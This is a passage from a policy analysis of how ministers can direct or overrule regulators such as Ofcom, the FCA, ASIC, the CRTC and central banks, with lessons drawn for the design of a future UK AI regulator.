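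On every ground, it is enough that the minister "believes" the change is needed. The bill set a stricter test for a separate power to direct Ofcom in special circumstances, which required the minister to have "reasonable grounds for believing" that a threat existed. A court could still strike down a direction based on a belief that no reasonable minister would hold, but the Act does not define "exceptional", and judges are usually reluctant to second-guess ministers on national security or foreign relations.

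### What a direction may not require, and what the public learns

A direction may not require Ofcom to include a particular recommended measure in a code, but the section does not ban directions to remove one. For example, Ofcom's first codes extended the use of automated tools that detect child abuse images. A minister could not have ordered Ofcom to add those tools but, on the wording of the section, could have ordered it to remove them if one of the grounds applied. As written, the limit does more to protect companies from overzealous ministers than to protect the public from lenient ones, though a court might read it more broadly, as a general bar on ministers choosing measures.

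The minister must give reasons for a direction, publish it and lay it before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. If the minister considers that openness would harm national security, public safety or relations with a foreign government, they may leave out the reasons or withhold the whole direction. If they withhold the direction, they must disclose in a published notice that it exists, which kind of code it concerns and why it is secret.

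Ofcom must still publish its own document. If the minister has withheld the reasons for a direction, Ofcom leaves out the direction's details, but the section still requires it to describe how it revised the draft. A careful reader could therefore often work out what had changed, but not the minister's reasons.

### How the grounds narrowed

The draft bill of May 2021 would have let the minister change a code "to ensure that the code of practice reflects Government policy". The government changed this wording to "for reasons of public policy" in the bill it introduced the next year. The charity Carnegie UK Trust called the new wording more normal in *The role of the state*, but could not tell what difference it would make in practice.

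In July 2022 the culture secretary offered, as a concession, to limit the power to exceptional circumstances and replace "public policy" with a list of grounds. The list included economic policy and the burden on business, which together cover most complaints a company might make to a minister. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned ministers about the plan in January 2023. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, then wrote to the government that the case for the economic grounds was "particularly poorly evidenced" and the whole concession "cosmetic and inadequate".

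The Act contains neither economic ground. This matters more for AI than any other change, because cost and lost investment are the usual arguments against testing models before release. The transparency changes came last, in September 2023, when the minister moved amendments to make use of the power more transparent as the bill was about to leave the Lords. Stowell (2023) thanked him for them.

### Carnegie UK's objections and the government's defence

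Carnegie UK's *Online Safety Bill*, a March 2023 briefing, collected the arguments against the power. The charity objected to ministers of any party intruding on decisions about speech. It also warned that companies could challenge a changed code in court, because Ofcom bases its drafts on evidence and a minister who overrules one on policy grounds may look irrational. Ofcom had noted that the "public policy" ground might weaken the regime. The minister could also keep sending drafts back until Ofcom gave in, all before Parliament saw anything.

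Carnegie UK supported an amendment by Lord Stevenson that would have replaced directions with letters in which the minister could comment on a draft code. The minister would have had to publish the letter within a week, and Ofcom would have had to consider the comments and publish an account of how it had done so. The Lords committee recommended something similar for national security, terrorism, public safety and child abuse, and added that it would expect Ofcom to follow the minister's advice in an emergency.

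Ministers defended the power. Paul Scully, then the minister for the bill, said some subjects would be beyond Ofcom's knowledge, particularly in national security and public health. He also thought publicity would deter abuse, since it would take "a pretty emboldened Secretary of State" to do deals with companies in public view. His predecessor, Damian Collins, stressed that the power applied only to drafts, and said a minister might want to step in because Ofcom had given technology companies "too easy a ride". Lord Parkinson promised that Parliament would always have the final say.

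The argument from knowledge is the strongest of these, but it justifies a binding order only where the minister has intelligence that cannot be shared with the regulator, and Ofcom already handles secret material. In other cases a letter would be enough. The argument from publicity is weaker. Lord Lipsey, a Labour peer, pointed out to Scully that the minister alone judges what is exceptional, and that by the time Parliament can question the judgement "the water has flowed under the bridge". Collins's example does not fit the Act that Parliament passed, because leniency towards companies is not one of the grounds for a direction and a minister cannot order that a specific measure be put in a code.

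Later events have supported his worry more than his defence of the power. Three years after the argument about ministers meddling, Collins and Sir Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary, complained at a hearing on the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) that Ofcom was doing less than the Act allowed. Collins thought Ofcom had misread the law by denying that companies have a duty to look for illegal content before anyone reports it. Lorna Woods, who co-wrote Carnegie's critique, admitted that her assumptions about how far the regulator would go without an explicit steer in the legislation had "perhaps proved unfounded".

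An AI regulator could easily turn out the same way, since it would face a few very large companies with better engineers and lawyers than its own. Giving ministers a broader power to make it toughen a code would also let them weaken one. Woods's point suggests it would be safer for Parliament to write the duties it cares about most into the Act.

### Whether ministers have used the power

As far as the official record shows, no minister had used section 44 by 19 December 2025. Kyle (2024) laid Ofcom's first illegal content codes before Parliament on 16 December 2024 by the ordinary route, telling MPs that Ofcom would issue them if neither House objected. They came into force the following March. DSIT's *Communications Act 2003* (2026), the technology department's yearly list of what ministers did under the communications statutes, covers the twelve months after Kyle laid those codes. It records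 two children's codes that he laid on 24 April 2025, and no direction. A secret direction would still have required a public notice.

The list for 2026 will probably not appear until the middle of 2027. At least one possible occasion for a direction has arisen since. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Minister for AI and Online Safety* (2026) includes a letter of 16 June about an update to the illegal content codes.

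Ministers may have influenced the codes earlier without issuing directions, since Ofcom has to consult the secretary of state while drafting and the sections on codes do not require anyone to publish the reply. Ministers can also write to Ofcom at any time. In October 2024, Kyle published a letter to its chief executive calling for the Act's protections to start as soon as possible.

### Two other ways to write a code

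Ofcom writes the code for television and radio without needing approval from ministers or a vote in Parliament. The Communications Act 2003 requires it to set standards for programmes, consult on a draft and publish the result. Ministers have a reserve power to make Ofcom tell broadcasters to carry an announcement or leave out specified material, but this power does not let them change the code. Carnegie UK argued that the arrangement works even for national security, citing the Russian state channel RT. The culture secretary and Ofcom exchanged public letters about RT in 2022 before Ofcom revoked its licence. RT's case also shows that ministers can make their wishes clear to Ofcom without having power over the code.

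In telecoms security, the secretary of state issues the code of practice. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 puts security duties on companies that run phone and broadband networks, and the code gives guidance on how to meet them. Before issuing it, the secretary of state consults Ofcom and the companies and lays a draft before Parliament, where either House has 40 days to reject it. Ofcom enforces the duties and must take the code into account. The government issued the first code in December 2022, and much of its technical content came from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

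This design makes sense where the state's own experts know more about the threat than the regulator does. It could be adapted to AI quite easily: the AI Security Institute, now in the Cabinet Office, could draft a testing code for a minister to issue. The drawback is that there would be no independent draft. If the Institute's scientists wanted a test and the minister did not, the public would see only a code without the test.

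The telecoms code has one advantage over the Online Safety Act's codes, in that following it does not automatically count as complying with the law, and departing from it is not in itself an offence. If the minister deletes a measure, the underlying duty remains, and Ofcom can still argue that a company needed to take that measure.

### Changing the duty instead of the code

A code can recommend measures only for duties that exist, so a minister who can change the duties has little need to direct the regulator. The Online Safety Act has always allowed ministers to change some duties through regulations, which they write and Parliament can accept or reject but not amend. Ministers can revise the safety objectives that Ofcom's codes must serve and add to the list of priority offences that companies must actively prevent. In December 2025 they added cyberflashing and encouraging serious self-harm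 to that list.

Ministers can also use regulations to relax rules. DSIT's 2025 list includes two sets of regulations that affected advertising, an area where Ofcom's codes are supposedly beyond ministers' reach. Neither involved a direction to Ofcom. One delayed the restrictions on advertising less healthy food from October 2025 to January 2026. The other exempted advertisements that promote a brand without showing a particular product.

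The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives ministers a much larger power of this kind over AI. The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if it searches the live internet or lets users share content, but not if it only generates its own answers. When Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok, it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. Section 248 of the new Act inserts section 216A into the Online Safety Act to close this gap. Section 216A lets the secretary of state, by regulations, amend or repeal any provision of the Online Safety Act except its definition of harm, to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI to commit priority offences. The regulations can put new duties on AI companies, give Ofcom power to write codes about those duties, and exempt specified kinds of service.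 Both Houses must approve them.

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) defends this on the grounds that the evidence about which measures work was not yet ready, and that waiting for another suitable bill would take too long. It adds that the two purposes limit the power, and that any new duties will resemble existing ones.

Critics object more to the method than to the need for speed. Yan (2026), in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, quotes Woods as saying that the change amounts to about a third of the Act, and reports worries that companies will find it easier to lobby a few ministers than hundreds of MPs. Elena Abrusci, a law lecturer at Brunel University, told Yan that the approach was not dramatically new, since ministers could already extend the Act's list of offences. The Act requires only the ordinary vote in Parliament. Parallel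 Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records a demand in the Lords for something like the super-affirmative procedure, in which a minister must publish a proposal and consider Parliament's comments before seeking a vote.

Section 216A also doesn't require ministers to ask for the regulator's opinion before setting thresholds for AI services. When ministers set similar thresholds for social media, the user numbers above which a company faces extra duties, the Online Safety Act required Ofcom to do research and give advice first. Ofcom published its advice, so anyone could have seen if ministers departed from it. Kyle followed it in December 2024, despite objections that it missed small but risky sites.

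DCMS, the department now in charge of online safety, opened a consultation on 8 December 2026 that runs until 26 January 2027, with the first regulations due to follow later that year (*Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). Ministers must report to Parliament on progress by 31 December 2026.

### If a minister wanted to drop a pre-release test

Suppose an AI regulator's code requires developers to test each frontier model before release for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A developer tells ministers that the test will delay its next model by two months, and a minister wants the test removed. The minister's options depend on which design the AI law copied.

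| Design | Could the minister remove the test? | What Parliament could do | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act code | Yes, on one of the listed grounds | Approve or reject the whole code | The direction, or a notice that one exists, and the regulator's account of its changes |
| Broadcasting code | No, only ask the regulator to | Nothing, without a new Act | The regulator's consultation, if it agreed to a change |
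| Telecoms security code | Yes, by issuing a new code after consultation | Reject the whole code within 40 days | The minister's draft |
| Regulations that change the duty | Yes, by narrowing the duty or exempting the developer | Approve or reject the regulations | The regulations and the debate on them |

Under the Online Safety Act's rules, the two-month delay would not be a lawful reason for a direction, because cost to business is not a ground. Relations with a foreign government are a ground, and most frontier developers are American. Yan notes that US politicians, including Vice President JD Vance, have criticised the Act for restricting American companies. If the US government threatened trade measures over the British test, a minister could sincerely believe that dropping it was necessary, and could cite the same relations as grounds for withholding the direction's contents. The test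 would be dropped, as the developer had asked, and the public would learn only that it was gone and that a direction on the code existed.

Such a minister would also have repeated opportunities to intervene. Collins reassured MPs that codes are fixed once Parliament has approved them, but an AI code would need updating perhaps every few months, and the minister could give a direction on each set of amendments the regulator submitted. If the test were in a code with the same rules as the terrorism code, which is plausible for a test about weapons, the minister would not need exceptional reasons, could order a review at any time, and would not need a vote in favour from either House.

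A bill could keep most of section 44 and avoid the worst of this problem by barring directions that remove a particular test from the code, as well as those that add one. It could also drop the rule that following the code counts as compliance, so a developer that skipped the test could still be in breach of its general duty to make the model safe.

Those changes would achieve little if the same bill let ministers rewrite the duties by regulations. Section 216A would be hard to use to drop this test, because ministers must use it to reduce harm and it covers only illegal content and listed crimes, which leaves out a test of whether a model could evade human control. But the section also allows exemptions for kinds of AI service, and a minister could include one in a package that was protective overall. An AI Act with a similar power and a wider purpose would let a minister exempt a class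 of models that included one company's next release, so that the company no longer had to follow the test even though it remained in the regulator's code.

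## Directions that set priorities

A minister who failed to get a test removed from an AI regulator's code could instead ask the regulator to concentrate on something else. Developers' duties and the recommended test would stay the same, but fewer staff would check whether developers had run it. Ministers in several countries have formal powers to set a regulator's priorities. British ministers mostly use documents that the regulator must take into account, while Australian and Canadian ministers can issue directions that it must follow.

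### Taking into account and complying

British statutes usually describe the weaker duty as a duty to "have regard" to a document. In a 2004 case about how the London borough of Newham housed homeless people, the Court of Appeal accepted that a council could depart from government guidance if it explained why. Judges will quash a decision if the regulator ignored or misread the document, but rarely because the regulator gave it too little weight.

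A regulator that must comply with a direction cannot weigh it against other considerations. Suppose a minister directs an AI regulator to put criminal misuse of models ahead of the risk that models escape human control. The regulator must do so even if its scientists think the order is a mistake, and it can dispute only what the direction means and whether the minister had the power to give it. If the same priority appeared in a document to which the regulator must only have regard, its board could keep half its testers on loss of control and publish its reasons. The minister might object but would have no legal remedy.

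### Ofcom's statements of strategic priorities

Ministers can issue a statement of strategic priorities to Ofcom for telecoms, radio spectrum and post under the Communications Act 2003, and another for online safety under the Online Safety Act 2023. The procedures for issuing them are nearly identical.

1. The secretary of state consults Ofcom on a draft, allowing it at least 40 days to respond, along with anyone else they consider appropriate.
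2. The secretary of state makes any changes they think necessary and lays the draft before Parliament. Either House can block it within 40 days, but neither can amend it.
3. If neither House objects, the secretary of state may designate the statement, which gives it legal effect, and must publish it.
4. Ofcom has 40 days, or longer if the secretary of state allows, to publish a written explanation of what it will do as a result.
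5. Ofcom publishes a review of what it has done after every twelve months.

Ministers may not amend a statement for five years unless there has been a general election or a "significant change" in government policy, or they think it conflicts with Ofcom's general duties. The exception for policy changes leaves the limit with little force, since the government decides when its own policy changes. So far, ministers have been slow to issue new statements. They designated the first telecoms statement in October 2019 and the second in April 2026. The trade body techUK had called the draft of the second "long-awaited" in *DSIT publishes Statement of Strategic Priorities for telecoms and spectrum* (2026).

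The procedure is slow. The UK's *Government response to draft Statement of Strategic Priorities for online safety* (2025) records that consultation opened on 20 November 2024, and the statement took effect in July 2025. The second telecoms statement took nine months from consultation to designation. Frontier AI developers can release several models in nine months, so a statement about AI would have to stay general, or parts of it would be out of date by the time it took effect.

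The *Statement of Strategic Priorities for Online Safety* (2025) from the technology department, DSIT, lists five priorities: building safety into services from the start, holding companies to account, adapting quickly to new harms such as AI-generated content, helping users resist disinformation, and encouraging better safety technology. The department accepted that Ofcom, as the independent regulator, would decide how best to respond. DSIT's *Statement of Strategic Priorities for Telecommunications, the Management of Radio Spectrum* (2026) is organised around economic growth, and in it the department asks Ofcom to help maximise the growth and innovation benefits of AI. The two statements do not contradict each other in law because they cover different functions, but the same executives divide Ofcom's staff and attention between guarding against harms from AI and helping it spread.

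Unlike New Zealand's law on directions, neither Act forbids a statement about a particular company. In the 2026 telecoms statement, ministers repeatedly name Openreach, the BT subsidiary that owns most of Britain's local telephone network, and ask Ofcom to prevent it from offering terms that would damage competition while rivals are still establishing themselves. The UK government's *Proposed Statement of Strategic Priorities for telecommunications, the management of radio spectrum* (2026) reports more than 70 responses to the consultation, many from BT, its smaller rivals and their trade bodies. Most of the rivals wanted closer monitoring of Openreach's prices. Ministers explained why they refused some of the rivals' other requests, such as a rule requiring Openreach to offer every network identical terms for its ducts and poles. These companies were lobbying, but the public can read a summary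 of who wanted what. If ministers consulted on priorities for frontier AI, they would also hear mainly from the few companies affected and their competitors, and would need to publish at least as much.

### What Ofcom did in response

Pettifer (2019), in *Statement of Strategic Priorities*, replied for Ofcom to the government's first telecoms statement. Ofcom had taken the draft into account when it finished its annual plan, and was satisfied that the final version required no further changes. The government had also suggested a review of rural roaming, which would let phones in the countryside switch to whichever network had a signal. Pettifer declined because Ofcom had studied the idea the year before and the mobile companies had since proposed sharing masts instead. The refusal was lawful and reasoned, but Ofcom held the letter back until after the December general election, so voters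 could not read it beforehand.

Ofcom replied to the online safety statement on 25 July 2025 (Taylor Wessing, *Ofcom marches on with OSA while calls for more grow louder*, 2025), 23 days after the statement took effect. The Online Safety Act Network's *Response to Ofcom Plan of Work 2026/7* called the reply a "fairly thin collation" of work already under way. The Network, which works with more than 70 campaign groups and academics, wants stricter enforcement, but its evidence is easy to check. It counted 17 mentions of growth in Ofcom's draft plan and none of safety by design, the government's first priority. The plan's section on online safety did not mention AI or chatbots. At a public meeting, Ofcom's leaders answered that the statement informed everything they did and that the plan was not meant to cover everything.

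Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, replied to the second telecoms statement on the 39th of the 40 days allowed. Dawes (2026) matched each priority to a piece of work, and Ofcom had already finished, started or planned most of that work.

Pettifer's letter suggests that Ofcom sees the draft months ahead and adjusts early, which would explain why its formal replies report no changes. Ministers may also ask for what they know Ofcom is already doing, or the statements may achieve nothing. An outsider cannot tell which is true, because Ofcom has to say what it will do but not what it would have done otherwise. The duty would be more useful if the regulator also had to list what it will do less of.

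Ministers have also given Ofcom less formal instructions. In June 2026, a week after Dawes's reply, the technology secretary set out six growth goals for the year. *Ofcom growth goals* (Kendall, 2026) gave dates for many of them, including a publication on AI in telecoms in the second half of 2026 and a review of the broadband market in Hull that October. Kendall thanked Ofcom for helping to develop the goals, so they were partly an agreement. But the letter was much more precise than the statement it built on, and it needed no consultation, parliamentary stage or five-year wait. Kendall left online safety out for the time being and asked officials to return to the question in the autumn.

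Ministers can also cite a statement when they write to a regulator. In October 2025, after the attack on a Manchester synagogue, Kendall (2025) quoted the government's priority on hate forums in a letter, *Implementation and enforcement of the Online Safety Act*, and asked Ofcom for an urgent account of its enforcement against antisemitic content and where it might go further. Ministers also discuss their priorities with Ofcom in person. Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, wrote to thank three ministers for a meeting on 7 July 2026 about their priorities for the coming months. Ofcom lists many such letters on its *Public correspondence* page, although the provisions on strategic priorities require it to publish only its replies to the statements and its yearly reviews.

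### The Treasury's remit letters

The Treasury has a similar power over the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that checks whether banks and insurers are sound. At least once in each Parliament, it must send them "recommendations", usually known as remit letters, about the government's economic policy, to which they should have regard. The Treasury must publish the letters and lay them before Parliament, but neither House can block them. Since a 2023 change in the law, the regulators have had to report within a year on what they have done about each recommendation, or why they have done nothing.

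Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, sent new remit letters in November 2024 asking the regulators to do more for growth. In a speech the same day, she argued that the rules made after the 2008 financial crisis had gone too far in trying to eliminate risk. Parliament had already given both regulators a secondary objective on growth and competitiveness in 2023, so she was asking them to give more weight to an existing legal duty.

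The next request had no statutory basis. In late December 2024 the prime minister, the chancellor and the business secretary wrote to regulators across the economy asking for ideas to promote growth, with replies due by mid-January. Ofcom replied on 15 January 2025 and the FCA the following day. On 21 January ministers forced out the chair of the competition authority, which probably discouraged other regulators from treating the letters as optional.

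Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, offered a long list of measures, but he also told ministers that more risk-taking would mean more failures and asked them to help decide how much failure was tolerable. This is the most useful kind of reply because it makes ministers share responsibility for the extra risk. An AI regulator told to speed up approvals could likewise ask how much more risk of an accident the government would accept, and publish the question.

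One of the FCA's measures changed how firms behaved without a new rule. Mortgage lenders must test whether a borrower could still pay if interest rates rose. In March 2025 the FCA reminded them that its rule allowed more flexibility than many were using, and several large lenders soon lowered the rates at which they tested, which let the same household borrow more. This sequence is consistent with the government's request having had an effect, though competition between lenders and falling interest rates were also pushing test rates down. Whether the change was wise will depend on how many of those borrowers default.

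### Directions to Australia's financial regulators

Section 12 of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) Act lets the minister direct ASIC on policies and priorities, but not on cases. Section 12 of a separate Act gives ministers a similar power over the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. Under both Acts, the minister must publish a direction in the official gazette within 21 days and table it in both Houses within 15 sitting days of publication, but neither House has a vote on it.

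On the public record to 2025, ministers had used their power to direct ASIC once and had never used their power to direct APRA. The one direction was in 1992, when the attorney-general told ASIC's predecessor how to work with federal prosecutors on serious corporate crime.

The ban on directing ASIC about particular cases has one exception. Under section 14 of its Act, the minister can order it to investigate a particular matter if this is in the public interest. The minister can therefore start an investigation but cannot order ASIC to drop one. This arrangement would suit an AI regulator quite well, since developers are far more likely to lobby against an investigation of themselves than for one. But a minister could still order an investigation of a company that had annoyed the government.

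Ministers prefer to write a non-binding "statement of expectations", to which the regulator replies with a "statement of intent". After a royal commission exposed misconduct in Australian banking in 2018, ASIC adopted the motto "why not litigate?". In his August 2021 statement of expectations, the treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, asked ASIC to look for ways to support the country's economic recovery from the pandemic, and ASIC moved away from its emphasis on going to court. ASIC had also gained a new chair that June, so the letter was not the only possible cause. But the episode suggests that a minister might never need section 12, because a letter is quicker and more flexible, and the regulator knows that a direction could follow.

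### Canada's three policy directions

The Canadian cabinet issued binding directions to the telecoms regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), in 2006, 2019 and 2023. The Telecommunications Act allows directions "of general application on broad policy matters". The minister must consult the CRTC, publish a draft, lay it before both Houses, take comments and wait 40 sitting days, but Parliament doesn't vote on the direction. A direction does not apply to a case on which the CRTC has finished taking submissions within the past year, which stops ministers from changing the policy just before a decision. Cabinet can also vary individual telecoms decisions, so it doesn't have to rely on directions alone.

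The 2006 direction required the CRTC to rely on market forces as far as feasible and to regulate no more than necessary. It also ordered a review of the rules that made the large telephone companies rent parts of their networks to rivals. The CRTC finished that review in March 2008 and began to phase out some of the obligations.

The 2019 direction came from a different government, which wanted lower prices. It required the CRTC to consider how its decisions could promote competition, affordability, consumers' interests and innovation, and to explain this in the decisions. That August the CRTC sharply cut the wholesale rates that small internet providers pay to use the big companies' networks. The big companies challenged the cut, and in May 2021 the CRTC concluded that it had miscalculated and largely restored the older, higher rates. The direction was still binding, and the CRTC was able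 to explain how its decision complied because higher rates encourage companies to invest in networks, and investment supports innovation and, eventually, competition.

The government let the 2021 decision stand, but in May 2022 it proposed a third direction, which took effect in February 2023 and replaced the other two. It was far more specific, requiring the CRTC to keep a system of wholesale internet access and make it work better. In March 2023 the CRTC opened a review and cut some rates by 10% in the meantime. In November it ordered the two largest telephone companies, Bell and Telus, to give competitors temporary access to their fibre networks in Ontario and Quebec, and in August 2024 it extended access across the country. Bell responded to the November order by cutting more than C$1 billion from its planned investment, as the credible commitment argument predicts when investors see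 policy swing. The CRTC also got a new chair from the competition authority in January 2023, and she might have taken much the same course without a direction.

All three directions had the same legal force, but the vaguest had the least effect. The 2019 direction bound the CRTC to four competing aims, which left it almost as free as a duty to have regard to them would have. Kendall's goals for Ofcom are not binding, but they have deadlines, so people would be more likely to notice if Ofcom missed one.

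| Power | The regulator's duty | Instructions about one firm or case | Parliament's role | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements for Ofcom | Have regard, and reply within 40 days | The Acts do not forbid them | Either House can block the draft | Telecoms in 2019 and 2026, online safety in 2025 |
| Treasury remit letters | Have regard, and report back within a year | Must concern economic policy | Receives the letter | At least once in each Parliament |
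| Section 12 directions to ASIC and APRA | Comply | The Acts forbid directions about a case | Receives the direction afterwards | ASIC once, APRA never (to 2025) |
| Canadian policy directions | Comply | Must apply generally | Receives the draft, with no vote | 2006, 2019 and 2023 |

### Whether priorities can move enforcement on their own

Ofcom's work on "small but risky" websites, such as suicide forums, is a good test of priority-setting because the government set a priority for these sites instead of a rule. The thresholds that Kyle set in December 2024 left them out of the Online Safety Act's extra duties. His department's draft statement, already out for consultation, asked Ofcom to regulate these sites effectively under the duties that still applied to them.

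According to its annual report for 2025/26, Ofcom then set up a taskforce and an enforcement programme for small but risky services, which it presents as consistent with the government's priority. It took action against seven file-sharing services over child abuse material, against the provider of a suicide forum, and against Novi, which runs an AI companion chatbot, over age checks. In May 2026 it fined the forum's provider £950,000. Ofcom used its ordinary powers, without any amendment to the Act or special rules for small sites. A regulator guided only by user numbers would probably have left these companies until last.

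So enforcement can shift without any change to a rule. It is much less clear that the statement caused the shift. Ofcom opened the forum investigation in April 2025, a month before ministers laid the final draft before Parliament and almost three months before Ofcom had to have regard to it. The previous September, Dawes (2024) had replied to a letter from Kyle about these sites, saying that Ofcom had already developed plans for them. Kyle's letter may have sped up those plans, or Ofcom may have reached the same view by itself. Either way, the formal statement came last, and its main effect was probably to make it awkward for Ofcom to stop.

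A minister could use priorities to weaken enforcement just as easily, and that would be harder to notice. Ofcom announces its investigations and fines, so the public can see when it turns to a new target, but regulators don't usually announce the inquiries they decide not to open. Suppose an AI regulator has 40 evaluators and moves 30 of them to cyber-attacks after a minister's statement. Developers are still expected under the code to test whether a model could evade human control, and the regulator can truthfully say that it has dropped nothing. But the ten evaluators left to cover every other risk may check that test at only one company a year, and the companies will soon realise this.

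The minister may have been right to ask for the move if cyber-attacks were the more urgent danger. A duty to have regard gives elected politicians influence over that choice while letting the regulator object in public. A binding direction would add little except the power to silence that objection. But the public could judge the choice only if the regulator's reply showed how many staff and inspections it gave to each risk before the statement and how many it plans to give afterwards.

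## Directions that override a particular decision or rule

A developer whose model the regulator has just refused to approve wants a minister to reverse the refusal, because a change of priorities would help slowly, if at all. Most statutes that contain a direction power, including the Australian and Canadian ones, bar ministers from doing this. A few laws, mostly in central banking, let ministers overrule a regulator on a single decision or rule.

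### Why ministers rarely get power over single cases

Suppose a regulator approves frontier models that pass a published set of tests. Four companies' models pass and a fifth company's fails. If a minister orders the regulator to approve the fifth model anyway, the other four companies have paid to meet a requirement that the minister waived for a competitor, and next time they may spend the money on lobbying instead.

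Companies are also entitled to a fair hearing. Before a regulator refuses or revokes a licence, it normally has to tell the company the case against it and consider the reply. This is pointless if the person who makes the decision has read neither the case nor the reply. In a 1970 English case, a company, Lavender, appealed to the housing minister for permission to dig gravel on farmland. His policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. The High Court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had heard the appeal but left the decision to the agriculture minister, who had not heard it.

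The worst danger of these directions is retaliation. In the 1940s Frank Roncarelli, a Montreal restaurant owner, posted bail for hundreds of fellow Jehovah's Witnesses whom the police had arrested for distributing pamphlets. Maurice Duplessis, the premier of Quebec, told the head of the province's liquor commission to cancel Roncarelli's licence, and the restaurant closed within months. In 1959 the Supreme Court of Canada held that Duplessis had no legal power to give that instruction and made him pay damages. If the liquor statute had let Duplessis direct the commission on individual licences, Roncarelli would have had to prove a bad motive, which is much harder than proving a lack of legal power.

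A minister who could order an AI regulator to approve or block a particular model could favour or harm a company, with billions at stake. Banning such orders also protects honest ministers, because they can truthfully tell a party donor that they have no power to help.

### The EU's ban on instructions

EU law goes furthest in restricting such directions. The European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 telecoms directive, says national regulators may not "seek or take instructions from any other body" when carrying out their tasks under it. Only appeal bodies may suspend or overturn a regulator's decisions, so a minister cannot reverse even a badly wrong decision. National constitutions may still provide for some supervision.

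The Court of Justice explained the reasons for such bans in cases against Germany. The 2010 data protection case (C-518/07) concerned the offices that check how private companies use personal data. Germany argued that its state governments supervised these offices only to ensure they obeyed the law, and that democracy required an unbroken chain from voters through ministers to officials. The Court held that the risk of political influence was enough to breach the rule, because an office might adjust its decisions in advance to suit its supervisor. A state government might also want leniency for a company that mattered to the regional economy, or for itself, since it handled personal data too.

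On democracy, the Court answered that parliaments could still appoint the heads of these offices, define their powers and require reports from them. It did not ask for proof that any government had interfered, although its adviser, Advocate General Ján Mazák, had recommended dismissing the case for lack of such proof.

In the 2021 energy case (C-718/18), the instructions took the form of general rules. German law let the federal government set the methods the energy regulator used to calculate what network companies could charge. The Court ruled that, under EU directives, only the regulator could set those methods. Governments could issue general policy guidelines, but not on matters reserved to the regulator, and even the national parliament could not reassign those matters. Germany changed its law at the end of 2023. A drawback of the ruling is that German voters can no longer remove the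 people who decide who pays for new power lines, which is a political question.

A third case, from 2009, is the closest parallel to the AI industry. Deutsche Telekom was building a fast new network and did not want to share it with rivals. The German parliament passed a law that restricted regulation of "new markets". The law named no company, but everybody knew it would help Deutsche Telekom. The Court struck it down because it limited the regulator's discretion.

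The suspicion behind these rulings applies quite well to AI. Governments buy AI systems, try to attract the companies that make them, and want them to bring economic growth, so a minister who instructs an AI regulator is often an interested party. But the AI Act omits the ban on instructions from its rules for national authorities, and the rulings do not bind Britain.

### Overruling a central bank

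A central bank's decision on interest rates applies to everyone, so the objections about favoured firms and fair hearings mostly do not apply. The objection about credibility still does, since governments are tempted to cut rates before an election. Several countries nevertheless let ministers overrule the bank, on the grounds that an elected official should have the final say on a decision that can put hundreds of thousands of people out of work.

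Section 4 of the Bank of England Act 1946, which nationalised the Bank, lets the Treasury give the Bank any directions it thinks necessary in the public interest, after consulting the governor. The Treasury does not have to publish them. No government is known to have used the power.

When Parliament gave the Bank control of interest rates in 1998, it took monetary policy out of section 4 and created a much narrower power to direct it. Under section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury may direct the Bank on monetary policy only if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The Treasury must give the direction in an order laid before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case. No government has used this power either, even during the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic.

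A third British power is usefully limited, because the chancellor cannot declare the emergency alone. The Financial Services Act 2012 requires the Bank of England to notify the Treasury when it sees a material risk to public money, for example because a large bank may need a rescue. The Treasury can direct the Bank to act against a serious threat to financial stability only after receiving that notice.

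Australia relies on publicity when the government overrides its central bank. Under the Reserve Bank Act 1959, the treasurer and the bank's board must first try to settle a disagreement over policy. If they fail, the board gives the treasurer a written statement of its view. The government can then set the policy by formal order, but it must tell the bank that it accepts responsibility for the policy. Within 15 sitting days, it must also lay the order, its own explanation and the board's statement before Parliament, so voters and investors can read both sides soon after the decision.

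No Australian government has used the procedure. An independent review recommended abolishing the power in 2023, and the government agreed at first. Former treasurers and former governors of the bank objected, arguing that elected officials should keep ultimate responsibility. Parliament kept an override when it reformed the bank in 2024.

### What an unused power does

Section 7 of the Reserve Bank of India Act is almost identical to Britain's section 4. It lets the government direct the bank in the public interest after consulting the governor, without having to publish the direction. No government had used it before the finance ministry invoked the consultation step in autumn 2018. The ministry wanted looser limits on lending by weak state-owned banks, easier credit for small firms, relief for power companies that could not repay their loans, and a share of the Reserve Bank's large reserves.

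The public knew little about this until October, when Viral Acharya, a deputy governor, warned in a speech that governments which undermine their central banks eventually suffer for it in the financial markets. Newspapers then reported the letters. At a board meeting on 19 November, the bank gave lenders an extra year to build a capital buffer and agreed to set up a committee on its reserves. Urjit Patel, the governor, resigned three weeks later, citing personal reasons. The government replaced him with Shaktikanta Das, a former finance ministry official. In August 2019 the bank agreed to pay the government a record 1.76 trillion rupees, on the committee's advice.

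The government got much of what it wanted without issuing a direction. Section 7 was probably not the only cause, because the government also appointed the governor and had its own nominees on the board. But the consultation step let officials threaten the governor without having to defend a formal decision or show it to Parliament. The Court of Justice worried about this kind of adjustment in advance.

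An override power can also be harmless, or even useful, when it goes unused. If an Australian treasurer threatened to overrule the Reserve Bank, the governor could reply that the board would gladly put its objections in writing for Parliament to read. The threat is weak because carrying it out would put those objections before Parliament. A treasurer who dislikes a rate rise but doesn't use the power also has a harder time blaming the bank, because the government could have stopped the rise.

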